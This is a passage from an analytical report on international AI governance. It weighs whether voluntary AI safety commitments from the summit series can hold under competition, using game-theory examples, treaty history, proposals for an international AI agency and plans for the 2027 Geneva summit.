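President Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, and its founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise regarded the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models. They also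 said that few African countries had joined, which is hard to reconcile with 10 of the 29 founders being African.

The organisation could still affect safety standards if it starts recommending its own tests. Its members would then have less reason to adopt methods from the Western-led network of safety institutes. Brazil and Indonesia, which signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Shanghai agreement, would be well placed to argue for a common method.

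## Whether promises without penalties can work

Nearly all the safety promises made at the summits are non-binding, and critics argue that such promises will fail when they matter most. Research on international agreements supports this criticism more for some promises than for others. A company gives up little by publishing a policy, but far more by holding back a profitable model while its rivals release theirs.

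The critics' argument has four premises:

1. The commitments have no legal force.
2. Nobody has the job of checking whether companies keep them.
3. A company that breaks a commitment loses little.
4. Competition rewards companies that break their commitments.

### What legal force adds

No summit text has legal force, although California now enforces one of the Seoul promises through its own law. But an agreement's strength depends on more than legal force. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal also consider how precise the rules are and whether a third party can interpret and apply them. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts this definition. By this measure the Seoul commitments are all soft, but to different degrees. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the Paris summit, whereas each company decides for itself what counts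 as an intolerable risk.

Abbott and Snidal argue that soft agreements are easier to reach, threaten sovereignty less and help governments cope with uncertainty. The summits support this argument. Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments less than seven months after Bletchley, while the EU took three years to pass the AI Act. China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and it is hard to imagine either accepting a treaty with inspections that year. A treaty might also have fixed a risk threshold before anyone knew where it should be.

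Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who argues that states choose soft law because breaking it would do less damage to their reputations. Some signatories may therefore have accepted the summit texts because they could abandon them with little harm to their reputations.

Non-binding agreements can later become binding law. Shaffer and Pollack expect this mainly where powerful states agree on a common approach. Where they disagree, governments tend to turn to whichever forum suits them and use one set of rules to undermine another, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food. AI currently looks more like the food dispute, since the EU has binding rules, the US government rejects global governance, and China has founded its own organisation. Summit promises are therefore more likely to become national or regional law than a treaty.

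### Easy promises and hard ones

Scholars of the managerial school are more hopeful about agreements without penalties. They find that governments usually keep their international agreements even when nobody enforces them. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change, so they recommend help and openness rather than punishment. The dispute over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro partly fits this account, because the companies that made the Seoul commitments had never defined "deploy".

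In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why a good record of compliance can mislead. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose agreements they would find easy to keep.

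Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how much it changes what the parties would have done anyway. They apply this test to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before the treaty was ratified, and two economists they cite concluded that it largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, the protocol's success provides little evidence about how to enforce a costly promise on AI.

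The Seoul commitments also vary in depth. The promise to publish a framework required little of the three companies that already had one, and more of the others. The deepest commitment was to stop work on a model that a company could not make safe enough, and leading developers have since loosened their own policies on this point. Downs and colleagues' theory would predict that pattern, though a few companies over two years are a small sample. Not all the companies have kept even the easier promise to publish a framework.

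### How competition changes the choice

An example shows why a developer might break a promise it would like everyone to keep. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to spend an extra month testing new models before release. The numbers in the table are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to A and B, in that order. In the last column, any developer that breaks the promise has a penalty of 3 subtracted.

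| What the developers do | No penalty (A, B) | Certain penalty of 3 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Both break it | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

Without a penalty, developer A does better by breaking its promise to run the tests, whatever developer B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so both skip the tests and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If breaking the promise is certain to bring a large enough penalty, each developer does better by keeping it.

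A penalty also works only if someone notices the breach. If inspectors catch a breach with probability *p*, breaking the promise while the other developer keeps it is worth 5 − 3*p* on average. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so inspectors would have to catch at least two-thirds of breaches for the penalty to remove the gain from cheating. The fewer breaches they catch, the larger the penalty must be. If they caught only a third, it would have to double from 3 to 6.

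Outside verification can sometimes work without any fine, because developers release models repeatedly. Suppose each can see whether the other ran its tests, and would respond to a breach by skipping its own tests from then on. A developer that breaks the promise gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, it should keep the promise when

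3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

So the promise can hold if both developers care enough about the future, but it is least likely to hold when the gain from breaking it is largest. If skipping the tests would win a decisive lead worth 20 instead of 5, *d* would have to be at least 0.89 for the promise to hold. A company that expected to win the race might not care about later rounds at all. This is the best argument for the critics' conclusion that voluntary promises fail when they matter most.

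Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation was enough to support a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation could not support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but deeper agreements needed stronger punishments.

Retaliation is also a worse remedy in AI than in trade. A country that retaliates by restoring a tariff mainly harms commerce, while a developer that drops its safety tests because a rival did puts the public at greater risk. A fine or the loss of a contract would punish the offender without making anyone else's model more dangerous.

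In the table, a company gains by breaking its promise, but this is not always true. After a dangerous release, it could lose customers or staff, or face government intervention. If these consequences reduced the 5 to less than 3, it would have no reason to break its promise while its rival kept to it. The delays to Astra and Mythos show that leading developers sometimes hold back despite competition. Competition therefore creates a serious risk that companies will break their promises, but does not make it certain.

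### Trade rules hardened, naval limits did not

Weak enforcement can be strengthened, as it was in world trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Under the later World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments made at the time without this protection against cheating.

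By contrast, the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships after the First World War, never brought violations under control. One Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. According to the historical research that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

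Both treaties were legally binding from the start, so they show that legal force alone is not enough. Climate policy is a closer match for the summits' voluntary language. The 1992 UN climate convention only encouraged countries to stabilise their emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol later set numerical limits for some developed countries. The Seoul ministers hoped to move from general concern to shared thresholds in a similar way, but never did.

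The naval case is also a warning about relying on transparency alone. Britain's institute, METR and campaign groups now do some of the checking that critics say is missing, but without a mandate from the summits. Their findings will change a company's behaviour only if a government, a customer or the company's own staff respond to them.

### The case for binding rules

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa announced a global call for AI "red lines" at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Their examples included AI that replicates itself without human control and the use of AI to design biological weapons, but they left the choice of red lines to governments.

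By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. The idea still has support at the UN, where Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the Global Dialogue in July (IISD, 2026). A binding ban would add legal force, but governments would still have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, a question the Seoul ministers left open.

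*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a more detailed enforcement plan based on nuclear institutions. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules for frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. Under a separate agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Losing access to those chips would be the penalty that the summit texts lack, and it would apply before a country had trained a dangerous model.

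Belfield thinks this is feasible because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. He also describes a way to check data centres without seeing what they are working on. Auditors would send coded challenges to random chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. China might accept such checks more readily than inspections of model weights.

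The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that more efficient methods would make it much less attractive, and developers keep finding them. The plan also relies on American leadership, which is missing for now. He sees the agency as growing out of the network of safety institutes, not as a rival to the summits, where governments would develop its safeguards over years or decades.

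### The American objection

The Trump administration opposes any such agency. Days after the call for red lines, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He repeated this in New Delhi.

His argument that such rules protect established companies has some basis, because a large developer can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. But rules that apply only above a high level of computing power or revenue, as California's do, avoid most of that burden. The administration also objects mainly to who enforces the rules. A penalty changes the choice in the table whether the American government or a global agency imposes it, and the American government could impose one on most leading developers without a treaty.

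### The case for a better-run series

Some reformers would keep the promises voluntary but organise the summits better. The January 2025 memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, from the University of Oxford and other institutions, praised the early summits for producing results without a formal structure. It warned that those results depended heavily on each host's skill and commitment. Its co-authors included Snidal, Belfield and researchers from Google DeepMind and China's Tsinghua University.

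The memo's main proposal is to divide the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced AI. Its suggested members are the EU and 15 countries, including China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, with leading AI companies as possible observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public. This would let a host pursue its own interests without displacing unfinished work on safety. However, the suggested members of Track 1 include no African or Latin American country, which would revive the complaint about exclusion.

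The other proposals are meant to carry work from one summit to the next:

- A small permanent team would work with staff appointed by each host and could track commitments.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, under an agenda that covers several years.
- Members would choose hosts two years in advance.
- Ministers and technical experts would meet between summits to review progress.

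These changes might have saved the plan for shared thresholds, but they would do less to reduce the temptation to break a costly promise. The permanent team could report that a company had broken a promise but could not punish the company, and each host would still have the final say over what its summit produced. The memo accepts these limits because stricter rules might drive governments away.

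Little had changed by July 2026, when an update of *The Future of the AI Summit Series* found that the series still relied on hosts to drive the agenda and on an improvised secretariat, although hosts were now known through 2028. The update again argued for two tracks and a more durable secretariat. It also called for technical meetings alongside the summits so that growing attendance would not crowd out work on frontier AI.

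Partnership on AI has promised to track commitments from past and future summits. It also planned to hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts and to discuss progress at UN meetings in 2026. A tracker would make broken promises easier to see, which could make them more damaging to whoever made them. But it can show clearly whether a promise was kept only if the promise was specific. For example, it could record that Mistral has not published a framework, but not whether another company's safeguards were "adequate".

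### What Switzerland has announced for Geneva

The Swiss government wants the 2027 Geneva AI Summit to produce partnerships and joint approaches with an effect "beyond the summit", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work. It estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs and ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or political outcomes.

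Some of the plans address the criticism that each summit starts afresh. Switzerland prepared its bid in close cooperation with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. This resembles the Oxford proposal for three hosts to plan together, but without a formal arrangement. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) paraphrases the minister Albert Rösti as also speaking of "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue.

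In May 2026, officials were still considering how to make the summit series more permanent. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop of more than 65 participants where they discussed this. Participants asked for a public register that would give every commitment a named owner and a deadline, along with reviews between summits and independent monitoring. They wanted a light arrangement that would not require a new bureaucracy. One model was a traffic-light system already used to follow up UN reviews of countries' human rights records.

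ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) also records repeated calls during the consultations for transparency about who sets the agenda, who may take part and how their advice affects the outcome. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has promised a series of preparatory events, "Road to Geneva", open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

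The plans announced in August 2026 do not include a permanent secretariat, a register of commitments, independent monitoring or a separate track for frontier AI. Switzerland has also chosen the priorities itself, as earlier hosts did. "Safe use" is broad enough to cover severe risks but does not require the summit to discuss them, and it emphasizes how people use AI rather than how companies develop it.

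Switzerland could still add a register before June 2027 without negotiating a treaty. The register would be most useful if companies made promises that outsiders could check, such as giving government testers at least four weeks with each new frontier model before release and publishing the dates. A company could still break such a promise, but it could no longer use vague wording as an excuse.
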